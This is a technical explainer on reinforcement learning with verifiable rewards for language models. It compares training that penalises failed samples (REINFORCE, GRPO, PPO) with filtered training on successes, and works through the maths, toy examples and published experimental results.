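# Penalising failed samples or training only on successes in language-model reinforcement learning

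## Two ways to use a failed answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers to questions that a program can mark. The model attempts the same question several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training then makes right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. Researchers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to mark. A simpler method discards the wrong attempts and trains the model to imitate the right ones, much as it would imitate solutions written by people. The two methods differ mainly in how they use wrong attempts. Experimental results published since 2024 differ on how much the wrong attempts help, often because of small details of the set-up.

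### The training loop

Each round starts from a prompt, such as "How many whole numbers between 10 and 50 are divisible by 7?" The model picks its words partly at random, so eight attempts will usually produce eight different texts, some ending in 6 (the right answer) and others in 5 or 7. Each complete text is called a sample, or rollout. A verifier then marks the samples. In mathematics, the verifier can be a very small program. For a counting task, *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) uses one that looks first for the last whole number on the answer line and compares it with the known answer. An answer that reaches the length limit counts as wrong, regardless of its content.

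*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of rewarding answers, in which every token (a word or piece of a word) of a correct answer receives +1 and every token of a wrong answer receives −1. A solution that is sound until an error in its last line therefore gets the same reward as nonsense, and its good lines are penalised as much as the error. A bad argument that happens to reach the right answer also gets full credit.

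After the marking, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, and the next round begins with new prompts. Rounds are large. Zhu and colleagues used 1,024 prompts per round, with eight samples each, for a total of 8,192 answers. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew 64 samples per question in *DeepSeekMath*.

### Two rules for the update

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each possible action. Here the policy is the language model, and the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes the answer $a$ to the prompt $x$ is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, which is very small for a long answer, so the formulas use its logarithm.

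Filtered training collects the correct samples in a set $\mathcal{D}^+$ and maximises their log-likelihood. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, write the objective as

$$\sum_{(x,a)\in\mathcal{D}^+}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid x).$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the model's own successes in place of a textbook.

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient rule, starts from a different goal, the average reward $J(\theta)$ that the model earns on its own samples. The direction in which the parameters should move to raise it is

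$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,\big].$$

In words: draw answers from the model, and change the log-probability of each one in proportion to its reward $r$. With rewards of +1 and −1, one round of samples gives an update that tries to increase

$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\;-\;\sum_{\text{wrong}}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x).$$

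The sum over correct answers is the same as in filtered training. REINFORCE also subtracts a sum over wrong answers. If a failure earned 0 instead of −1, the subtracted sum would vanish and the two rules would be the same, a connection that Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *STaR* for their own filtering method. Zhu and colleagues test the two sums separately. Positive-only training updates the model only on correct samples, and negative-only training updates it only on wrong ones.

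For any one prompt, the probabilities of all right and wrong answers add up to one, so raising the total for the right answers is the same as lowering the total for the wrong ones. If a training program had the exact probability of every possible answer, it would compute the same update from either group. In practice, it draws a small number of samples, such as eight or 64, and updates the model using only those. Any difference between learning from successes and learning from failures must come from this sampling, from how a method weights its samples, or from how long it keeps using them.

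Because a handful of samples gives a noisy estimate, most methods subtract a number from the reward before using it. This number is the baseline, and what remains is the advantage, positive or negative, which weights the update in place of the raw reward. Subtracting a fixed baseline leaves the average update as it was and reduces the noise. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, a second network of about the same size as the model learns to predict the baseline, which costs a good deal of memory. Shao and colleagues replaced it with something much cheaper in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO): the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt, counting the attempt itself. For $n$ samples with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the advantage of sample $i$ is

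$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

### One group of eight samples

Suppose the model answers a prompt eight times and two answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards have a mean of 2/8 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}$ = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the level and scale of the rewards.

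GRPO penalises failed samples even though their reward is zero. In this group of eight, the two successes are weighted +1.73 each and the six failures −0.58 each, so the total weight on making successes more likely equals the total weight on making failures less likely. Plain REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 lacks this balance. It weights the same two successes +1 each and the six failures −1 each, and penalties make up a larger share of the update on harder prompts.

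On a harder prompt, all eight samples may be wrong. Filtered training skips the prompt because there is no correct answer to train on. The prompt has no effect in GRPO either, because every reward equals the mean and so every advantage is zero. Plain REINFORCE lowers the probability of all eight answers, with no correct sample to make more likely instead. Xiong and colleagues found that such prompts can do serious harm.

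| Rule | Each correct sample (2 of 8 correct) | Each wrong sample (2 of 8 correct) | Each sample (0 of 8 correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, rewards +1 and −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

When all eight samples are correct, filtered training imitates them all and REINFORCE raises their probability, while GRPO again does nothing. GRPO therefore filters prompts instead of samples, and trains only on prompts with mixed results. This complicates comparisons between GRPO and filtered training, because they differ both in whether they penalise failed samples and in which prompts they use.

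### Samples from an older model

The REINFORCE formula assumes that the samples come from the current model. Training on such samples is called on-policy, and training on samples from an earlier version or a different model is called off-policy. Strict on-policy training takes a lot of computation, because each update changes the model and makes all existing samples slightly out of date. Shao and colleagues trained this way, making one update per batch of samples. Zhu and colleagues call their training on-policy too, but they split each batch of 1,024 prompts into portions of 256 and update the model after each one, so by the last portion the model differs slightly from the one that generated the answers.

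The standard correction is the importance ratio, the probability that the current model gives to a sample divided by the probability that the generating model gave to it. In practice programs compute it token by token:

$$s_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})},$$

where $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If the old model gave a token the probability 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.30, the ratio is 1.5, and the token counts one and a half times. Ratios can become very large when the two models drift apart, and a few tokens then dominate the update. Clipping puts a limit on this. PPO and GRPO maximise, for each token,

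$$\min\big(s_tA,\;\operatorname{clip}(s_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

in which $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. A token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its ratio has passed 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its ratio has fallen below 0.8. The limit does not apply in the opposite direction. If a penalised token has become more probable since the old model wrote it, with a ratio of 1.5, the penalty counts at the full 1.5.

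Many versions also subtract a KL penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Zhu and colleagues note that recent work on reasoning tasks sets this term very low or leaves it out.

### One attempt or many

How good a trained model looks depends on how many attempts it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Running $k$ attempts and looking for a success gives a very noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw a larger number of samples $n$ for each problem, count the correct ones $c$, and compute

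$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. In the earlier group of eight, which had two correct answers, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain neither, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79, while pass@1 is 0.25. Chen and colleagues advise against putting the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead, because the result is too low on average. Here it would be $1-0.75^4$ = 0.68. Their estimator is right on average, but when $k$ equals $n$ it can only be 0 or 1 for a single problem, so a test with few problems gives a rough number.

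Training can make a model more reliable but narrower, which raises its pass@1 and lowers its pass@k for large $k$. For example, it might turn model A, which solves each of two test problems in 30% of its attempts, into model B, which solves one in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other. Pass@1 is then 30% for A and 45% for B. With 16 attempts per problem, A almost certainly solves both (the chance of failing 16 times in a row is $0.7^{16}$, about 0.3%), while B still solves only one, for a score of 50%. Pass@1 rises with every increase in the probability of a right answer. Pass@k at large $k$ barely changes when that probability goes from 30% to 90%, but it depends heavily on whether the probability is 1% or zero.

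Entropy measures this narrowing. For a set of possible outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, it is $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is high when the probability is spread evenly and zero when one outcome has all of it. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If one of the four takes 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17. Eight samples from a model with very low entropy are nearly identical. This hurts pass@k and also gives the model less to learn from, since eight copies of one answer teach it little more than one copy does.

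The trade-off exists even without training. Chen and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, and found that one of their models did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and best on pass@100 at 0.8. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the majority vote over several samples correct more often but did not raise pass@k. Shao and colleagues took this as a sign that training had made right answers the model could already give more likely, without improving its basic abilities.

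Pass@100 reflects what a user gets only if the user can recognise the correct answer among a hundred samples. The strongest code model of Chen and colleagues solved 77.5% of their programming problems when unit tests selected the answer from 100 samples, 44.5% when the sample with the highest average log-probability was chosen, and 37.7% with a single sample. A user who has no way to check answers gets something near the two lower figures. A high pass@k is also useful to a researcher who wants to train the model further, because a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts can still supply a correct sample to learn from.

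### Where filtered training came from

Filtering was used before it was applied to language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) developed expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow tree search finds good moves, a neural network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. Each round restarts the imitation from scratch, though an online variant pools the data from all earlier rounds. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues applied this loop to written reasoning, replacing the search with a check of the final answer. Their model writes one solution per problem, and each round trains the original model afresh on the correct solutions, to avoid overfitting. They found that progress stops once the model can solve no new problems, because the problems it fails contribute no training data. For those problems,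 they showed the model the correct answer, had it write a justification, and trained on that text as if there had been no hint.

Three variants followed in 2023. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sample several answers per prompt, fine-tune the current model on the one with the highest reward, and repeat. Their rewards came from a model of human preferences; with a verifier, the same recipe keeps the correct answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), introduced by Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, usually means a single round of training on samples from the starting model. Yuan and colleagues looked for correct solutions that reach the answer by different calculations. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), by Gulcehre and colleagues, separates sampling from training. According to *Exploring Advanced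 Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024), a Grow step produces a large set of outputs, which several Improve steps then reuse. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified this to one Improve step after each round of sampling. The number of rounds determines how stale the data become. A single round of RFT uses answers from the starting model throughout training, while RAFT samples new ones at every stage and so stays much closer to on-policy training.

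## A four-answer example: what each rule does to the other answers

When an update changes the probability of one answer, the total probability of the others changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A toy model with four possible answers shows which answers gain probability and which lose it, and its numbers are simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. A and B are correct, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. They might reach the same number by different methods. C and D are wrong, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The model is therefore right 30% of the time, and C is its most common mistake.

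### One update at a time

Each answer has a score, called a logit and written $z$. The softmax function turns the four logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Training changes the logits, and the probabilities follow. When the model samples an answer $a$, REINFORCE moves each logit in the direction that changes $\log\pi_a$ fastest:

$$\frac{\partial \log\pi_a}{\partial z_v}=\begin{cases}1-\pi_a & \text{if } v=a\\ -\pi_v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

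A reward applies these changes as they stand, and a penalty reverses their signs. The program then multiplies them by the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Before that multiplication, the changes are:

| Update | A (correct, 0.2) | B (correct, 0.1) | C (wrong, 0.6) | D (wrong, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Reward B | −0.2 | +0.9 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
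| Penalise C | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Penalise D | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.9 |

Rewarding A lowers the logit of B, although B is also correct. The update contains no information about B, and it lowers B exactly as much as D, a wrong answer that is equally likely. Penalising C raises D as well as both correct answers, and it raises A twice as much as B because A is twice as likely. Penalising D raises C, the model's most common mistake, by 0.6, more than it raises A or B.

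Logits tell only part of the story, because an answer whose logit rises can still lose probability if another logit rises more. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update gives these probabilities, in per cent:

| Update | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| Reward A | 22.1 | 10.1 | 57.7 | 10.1 |
| Reward B | 20.2 | 11.3 | 58.3 | 10.2 |
| Penalise C | 20.8 | 10.3 | 58.7 | 10.3 |
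| Penalise D | 19.7 | 9.8 | 61.6 | 8.8 |

Rewarding A eventually harms B, but at first B gains a little because C loses so much more. If training keeps rewarding only A in small steps, B peaks at about 10.2% when A reaches about 27%, then shrinks towards zero.

The penalty on D immediately lowers the probability of both correct answers, even though their logits rise, and only C gains. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. A penalty always raises the probability of the most likely remaining answer, and the less likely the penalised answer was, the more probability the other answers lose to the most likely one. The effect has little to do with language, since *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in a bare softmax classifier, following an earlier demonstration by Ren and Sutherland. *SPS* (2026) describes it in the reinforcement learning of language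 models, where a few tokens often hold nearly all the probability.

In these single updates, penalising a common mistake seems to help and penalising a rare one seems to hurt. The model draws C six times as often as D, so the average has to weight each update by how often it occurs.

### Both rules have the same average update

Positive-only training rewards A in 20% of samples, rewards B in 10%, and does nothing in the rest. For the logit of A, the average change is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = +0.14. Negative-only training penalises C in 60% of samples and D in 10%, which changes the logit of A by 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = +0.14 on average. The other logits agree as well:

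| Average logit change per sample | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | +0.14 | +0.07 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| Negative-only | +0.14 | +0.07 | −0.18 | −0.03 |

This is no accident of the chosen numbers. The gradient of an answer's log-probability, which statisticians call the score, averages to zero over the model's own samples:

$$\sum_a \pi_a\nabla\log\pi_a=\sum_a\nabla\pi_a=\nabla 1=0.$$

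Splitting the sum into correct and wrong answers, and writing $p$ for the total probability of the correct ones, gives

$$\underbrace{\sum_{\text{correct}}\pi_a\nabla\log\pi_a}_{\text{positive-only}}\;=\;\underbrace{-\sum_{\text{wrong}}\pi_a\nabla\log\pi_a}_{\text{negative-only}}\;=\;\nabla p .$$

Both rules change the model in the same direction and at the same speed, and both raise the success rate. The argument doesn't depend on each of the four answers having its own logit, so it also holds for a real network, in which all answers share the same parameters. This restates the rule about fixed baselines, since with rewards of 1 and 0, positive-only training has a baseline of 0 and negative-only training has a baseline of 1. The rule depends on fresh samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that the baseline has a different role when the samples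 are old.

Unequal weights do not change the direction of the average update either. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives a general update with a weight $w_S$ on successes and $w_F$ on failures. Because the two sums are equal, the average for one prompt is $(w_S+w_F)\nabla p$. Changing the balance between the weights can change how much one prompt counts relative to another, since many methods make the weights depend on the success rate, but it cannot shift a single prompt's average update towards A or towards B.

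The equality holds only if the update uses the log-probability of the whole answer, the samples come from the current model, and every answer counts in full regardless of its length. Many programs break the last condition by dividing an answer's update by its number of tokens. If C were twice as long as the other answers, this division would halve its penalties relative to theirs. The average for negative-only training would become +0.08, +0.04, −0.06 and −0.06, while positive-only training would keep its old values. The losses published by Zhu and colleagues divide by length, so their two rules may not agree exactly even on fresh samples.

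### Where the difference comes from

In a real training run, each step is noisy and differs from the mean update. This noise can be measured as the average squared distance between a single sample's update and the mean update. In the example, it is 0.27 for positive-only training and 0.20 for negative-only training. Training on both kinds of sample lowers it to 0.09, with the failures adding a second estimate of the same direction. This case uses rewards of +0.5 and −0.5, which keep the mean update the same.

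The quality of that second estimate depends on how often the failures repeat. Suppose we replaced C and D with seven different wrong answers, each with a probability of 0.1. The noise would then be 0.21 for positive-only training, 0.61 for negative-only training and 0.19 for both together, so including the failures would reduce the noise very little. A penalty on one of many rare mistakes mostly shifts probability to the other mistakes.

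Noise also accumulates differently under the two rules. Rewarding an answer makes it more likely to be sampled and rewarded again, so if the first few correct samples happen to be A, there are soon few chances to reward B. A penalised answer comes up less often afterwards, which limits further penalties on it. Even the harmful penalty on D partly corrects itself on fresh samples, because it makes C more common and C is then penalised more often.

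Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, isolated this effect in a game with three options that give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared baselines half a point below and half a point above the value that minimises noise, so the amount of noise was the same for both. With the low baseline, some of 15 runs quickly settled on the option with reward 0.7. With the high baseline, all of them reached the best option, though sometimes slowly. A low baseline makes most updates increase the probability of whatever action the policy has just taken, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) studies baselines using an earlier measure of this behaviour, which is how fast an algorithm would approach certainty if the same action came up forever. It also cites earlier studies suggesting that making a policy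 less committal may matter more than reducing noise.

These results apply only loosely to language models. Those 15 runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps for unlikely actions, although Chung and colleagues saw similar behaviour with the ordinary policy gradient. A verifier also gives no reward to wrong answers, so positive-only training cannot settle on C the way their runs settled on the second-best option. It can only settle too early on one of the correct answers, which would reduce variety, as Zhu and colleagues later found.

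Reusing a batch for several updates adds another difference, because after the first update the samples come from a slightly older version of the model. The importance ratio can correct for this. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the score still averages to zero as long as the program uses the full ratio. Once the program clips or truncates the ratio, the average is no longer zero, and adding a constant to every reward changes the direction of training. Switching from positive-only to negative-only training adds such a constant, because it subtracts 1 from every reward, turning 1 and 0 into 0 and −1.

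Clipping also stops the two rules at different points. With the usual limit of 0.2, and with each answer treated as a single token, rewards stop pushing once A has reached 0.24 and B 0.12, a gain of 6 percentage points. Penalties stop pushing once C has fallen to 0.48 and D to 0.08, a loss of 14 points. On a prompt where the model is usually wrong, penalties thus have more room within one batch, and on a prompt where it is usually right, rewards do. (In a real model the limit applies to each token, so a long answer's total probability can move much further.)

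Some programs drop the unused samples and average over the ones they keep. This multiplies the average update by $1/p$ for positive-only training and by $1/(1-p)$ for negative-only training, which in the example gives factors of 3.3 and 1.4. If the success rate later rises to 80%, the positive-only factor falls to 1.25 and the negative-only factor rises to 5, so positive-only updates are enlarged most early in training and negative-only updates most late in training. Averaging separately for each prompt also changes the relative weight of the prompts. For example, a prompt with a success rate of 1% has its positive-only update multiplied by 100 whenever a correct sample turns up.

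Decugis and colleagues treat such overall factors as a hidden change to the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, removes part of this change because it divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its recent gradients were, which nearly cancels a constant factor. Noise also raises that measure, so if two rules have the same average gradient, the noisier one produces smaller steps along it.

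Decugis and colleagues also estimate how unequal weights affect entropy. Their formula contains a drift proportional to the difference between the total weight on successes and the total weight on failures. The average first step on fresh samples depends only on $w_S+w_F$, so it cannot produce this drift. If the drift is real, it must come from noise, clipping or a change in the relative emphasis on different prompts, and they do train their models with PPO's clipping.

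### The token-level explanation

Zhu and colleagues explain the benefit of penalties differently, through the effect of one sampled token on the logits of all the others. A real model chooses each token from its whole vocabulary with the same softmax, so the four answers can stand for four possible next tokens. Their formula for the change in logits, with a reward $R$ of +1 or −1 and a sampled token $y$, is proportional to

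$$\begin{cases}R\,\pi_{y}(1-\pi_{y}) & \text{for the sampled token}\\ -R\,\pi_v\,\pi_{y} & \text{for any other token } v.\end{cases}$$

They conclude that a penalty barely changes the probability of tokens the model is confident about, such as ordinary grammar in a wrong solution, because $1-\pi_y$ is close to zero. They also conclude that the probability taken from a penalised token goes to alternatives that already had high probability, and that the updates stop when the model stops making mistakes, which keeps overfitting from damaging what it has learned.

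The formula has an extra factor of $\pi_y$ compared with the REINFORCE rule, because it comes from a loss that uses the token's probability instead of its logarithm. The factor would be correct in a sum over all possible answers, where each answer must be weighted by its probability. For a sampled token, it counts the probability twice, because likely tokens already appear more often in the samples. With this factor, the two averages would no longer be equal. In the example, positive-only training would change the four logits by +0.030, +0.005, −0.030 and −0.005, while negative-only training would change them by +0.074, +0.037, −0.138 and +0.027, raising the logit of the wrong answer D.

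The training runs did not use that loss. The appendix of Zhu and colleagues gives the objectives they optimised, and these contain the importance ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. The gradient of the ratio is the ratio times the gradient of the log-probability. At the first update after sampling the ratio is 1, so the extra factor disappears and the plain REINFORCE rule remains. When Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to PPO and GRPO, they discuss clipping, the KL penalty and the use of advantages, but not the division by the old probability. It makes a large difference for rare tokens:

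| Probability of the penalised token | Fall in its logit, printed formula | Fall in its logit, ratio loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

Under the printed formula, a penalty pushes rare tokens as little as confident ones. Under the loss in the appendix, the push on a token with a probability of 1% is 100 times larger, close to the maximum. Penalties on unlikely tokens shift probability towards the most likely option. Le Roux and colleagues note that these penalties are infrequent on fresh samples, because the model seldom generates an unlikely answer.

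The corrected version still protects confident tokens, because both versions contain the factor $1-\pi_y$. Rewarded tokens get the same factor, so this protection is not specific to penalties. It also applies to confident errors, not just to correct grammar. If the model were 95% sure of the wrong answer C, one penalty would lower C's logit by only 0.05.

The claim that a penalty redistributes probability according to the model's prior also holds, but the update favours likelier answers more than a proportional split would. A proportional split would multiply the probabilities of A, B and D by the same factor, which would require their logits to rise equally. Instead, each logit rises in proportion to the answer's probability, so the single penalty on C in the example increases A's probability by 3.8% and those of B and D by 2.8%. Whether this helps depends on whether the model's second choice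 is better than its first, and a penalty contains no information about that.

Unlike positive-only training, negative-only training stops once the model gives only correct answers. Suppose training has eliminated C and D and left A with two thirds of the probability and B with one third. The average update is now zero under both rules. Negative-only training has no failed samples to learn from, so the model stops changing. Positive-only training still raises the logit of whichever answer it samples, by 0.33 for A or 0.67 for B, so the probabilities move randomly. These steps shrink on average as one answer approaches certainty, so the model tends to stay longer where A or B has nearly all the probability. GRPO also makes no updates here, because all the rewards are equal.

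However, the penalties stop only if the errors vanish completely. The printed formula would shrink the penalties as a mistake became rare, but the ratio loss gives a mistake that still has a 1% probability nearly the full push each time it appears. Because the network's parameters are shared across prompts, penalties on other prompts can also disturb the model's answers to a prompt it has already mastered. Zhu and colleagues report as a limitation that performance declined noticeably when they extended negative-only training over hundreds of updates, and they suspect that its protection of prior knowledge is too weak to last.

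### Why an entropy bonus is different

Rewarding variety is a more direct way to keep a model's answers varied. An entropy bonus does this by adding a small multiple of the entropy $H$ to the training objective. It changes the logit of $v$ by $-\pi_v(\log\pi_v+H)$, which lowers the options that are more likely than a typical one and raises the rest. In the example, the changes are +0.10 for A, +0.12 for B, −0.35 for C and +0.12 for D.

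The entropy bonus affects C much as a penalty would, but it favours the unlikely answers B and D over A, whereas a penalty on C helps A most. Zhu and colleagues object that an entropy bonus promotes implausible tokens and suppresses correct ones based only on their probability. If training raised A to 90%, the bonus would pull A down although it is correct, while negative-only training would never penalise it.

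A penalty does not always preserve variety, though. The example starts with an entropy of 1.089. A penalty on C raises it to 1.107 and a reward for A raises it to 1.114, but a penalty on D lowers it to 1.060. While the model's most likely answer is wrong, moving probability from it to almost any other answer increases variety. Once A becomes the most likely answer, rewards for A and penalties on rarer mistakes both concentrate probability on it. Zhu and colleagues measured higher entropy under negative-only training, and *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated the comparison on three models. The direction of the average update is therefore not enough to explain the higher entropy. Zhu and colleagues' runs also included a small entropy bonus, with a coefficient of 0.0001, but it was the same for every method, so it cannot by itself account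 for the gap between them.

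## The first comparisons, 2024 to early 2025

In February and March 2024, two research groups compared filtered training with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues) found that GRPO beat filtered training, while *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues) found that filtered training usually beat PPO. Both groups changed other things besides the treatment of wrong answers, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

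### Fresh samples and graded rewards

Shao and colleagues write all the methods they compare as one formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_t c(x,a,t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the samples, $|a|$ is the length of an answer, and $c$ is the weight the method puts on each token. Offline RFT samples from the starting model and gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers 0. Online RFT keeps these weights but samples from the current model. GRPO also samples from the current model, but its weights can be negative.

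Shao and colleagues ran the three methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions, and tracked its accuracy on two benchmarks. Offline and online RFT did about equally well at first, but online RFT was clearly more accurate later. They explain that the current model barely differs from the starting model early in training, so both methods learn from similar samples, and that the samples differ more as training goes on. The two methods differ only in the source of their samples, so the result is good evidence that fresh samples help even without penalties.

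GRPO did better still. Shao and colleagues credit its variable weights, since online RFT reinforces every correct answer equally and never penalises a wrong one. However, the two methods also used different rewards. Online RFT used a rule that checks the final answer, while GRPO used a reward model, a neural network that the researchers had trained on the rule's results to score each answer. Only GRPO had a KL penalty.

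When a reward model scores the answers, GRPO can give a correct answer a negative weight or a wrong answer a positive one. Suppose a prompt gets four wrong answers with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so GRPO weights them −1, −1, +1 and +1, and makes two wrong answers more likely. Online RFT would skip this prompt. GRPO's lead could therefore come from its penalties, from favouring some correct answers over others, or from learning on prompts that the model never solves.

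A version of GRPO in which the reward model scored every reasoning step did better than one with a single score per answer. This suggests that it helps to know where an answer went wrong, an idea that other researchers soon explored. *DeepSeekMath* shows the whole comparison only as learning curves, without final scores. The paper's main result, a rise from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, comes from a larger model with 7 billion parameters. It compares that model before and after GRPO, so it doesn't show how GRPO compares with filtered training.

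### The case for filtering

Havrilla and colleagues trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on two sets of word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. In the basic set-up, a correct final answer earned a reward of 1. They compared expert iteration, which drops the failures, with PPO, whose learned baseline generally gives failures a negative advantage. On GSM8K they also tried starting from a model that they had first fine-tuned on human-written solutions. These are the accuracies, in per cent, when the model always picks its most likely next token:

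| Test and starting point | Model size | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, fine-tuned first | 7B | 41 | 48 | 44 |
| GSM8K, fine-tuned first | 13B | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| GSM8K, not fine-tuned | 7B | 5 | 31 | 32 |
| GSM8K, not fine-tuned | 13B | 3 | 40 | 41 |
| SVAMP, not fine-tuned | 7B | 6 | 58 | 44 |
| SVAMP, not fine-tuned | 13B | 5 | 69 | 51 |

Expert iteration won four of the six comparisons, and by a wide margin on SVAMP. PPO's one-point lead on GSM8K means little, especially because the paper's text lists PPO's scores as 31% and 40%, which are expert iteration's scores in the table.

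Filtering did not make the models narrower either. For the fine-tuned 7B model, expert iteration raised pass@96 from 72% to 80%, and PPO raised it to 77%. Part of this gain restored variety that the earlier fine-tuning had removed, since the model's pass@96 had been 76% halfway through that fine-tuning, when it was less accurate on a single attempt. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that neither method found many solutions beyond those the model could already reach after light fine-tuning.

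The two methods differed in much more than their treatment of failures. Expert iteration drew 96 samples per question and removed duplicates, while PPO drew four. Expert iteration also restarted training from the original model in every round, which Havrilla and colleagues found crucial, while PPO kept updating the same model. PPO trained on fresher samples, because expert iteration sampled the whole training set before each round of training. If fresh samples help here as they did in *DeepSeekMath*, expert iteration won despite using older ones.

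Expert iteration probably benefited from using more samples. When training started from the fine-tuned model, PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 samples, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both took about a day because PPO's memory needs slowed it down. Havrilla and colleagues then cut expert iteration to four samples per question on GSM8K, without the earlier fine-tuning. It needed about as many samples as PPO, but its final accuracy fell by a few percentage points. PPO had been level or slightly ahead in this setting, so with equal sampling it would probably have been a few points more accurate.

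Another of their experiments dropped failures within PPO itself. For each prompt they generated $N$ samples and trained only on the $K$ with the highest reward, which makes the data more like expert iteration's. Most settings that discarded many samples lowered accuracy, and the best setting generated four samples and kept all four. This is weak evidence that the failures were useful. The experiment didn't test positive-only training, since some failures stay in the data whenever a prompt has fewer than $K$ correct answers.

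They also tried using failures without penalising them. They labelled each reasoning step "good" or "bad" according to how often continuations from that point reached the right answer. They then trained a model to write steps that matched a given label, and asked it for good steps at test time. It scored 45% and 51% at the two sizes, behind expert iteration. After a "bad" label it often wrote valid steps, so it had not learned what the labels meant. An equal mix of good and bad labels gave the worst results, and adding more good labels improved the results.

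### Locating the failed step

A wrong solution may contain several correct steps before its first mistake. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) studied whether wrong solutions are more useful when training targets the mistake.

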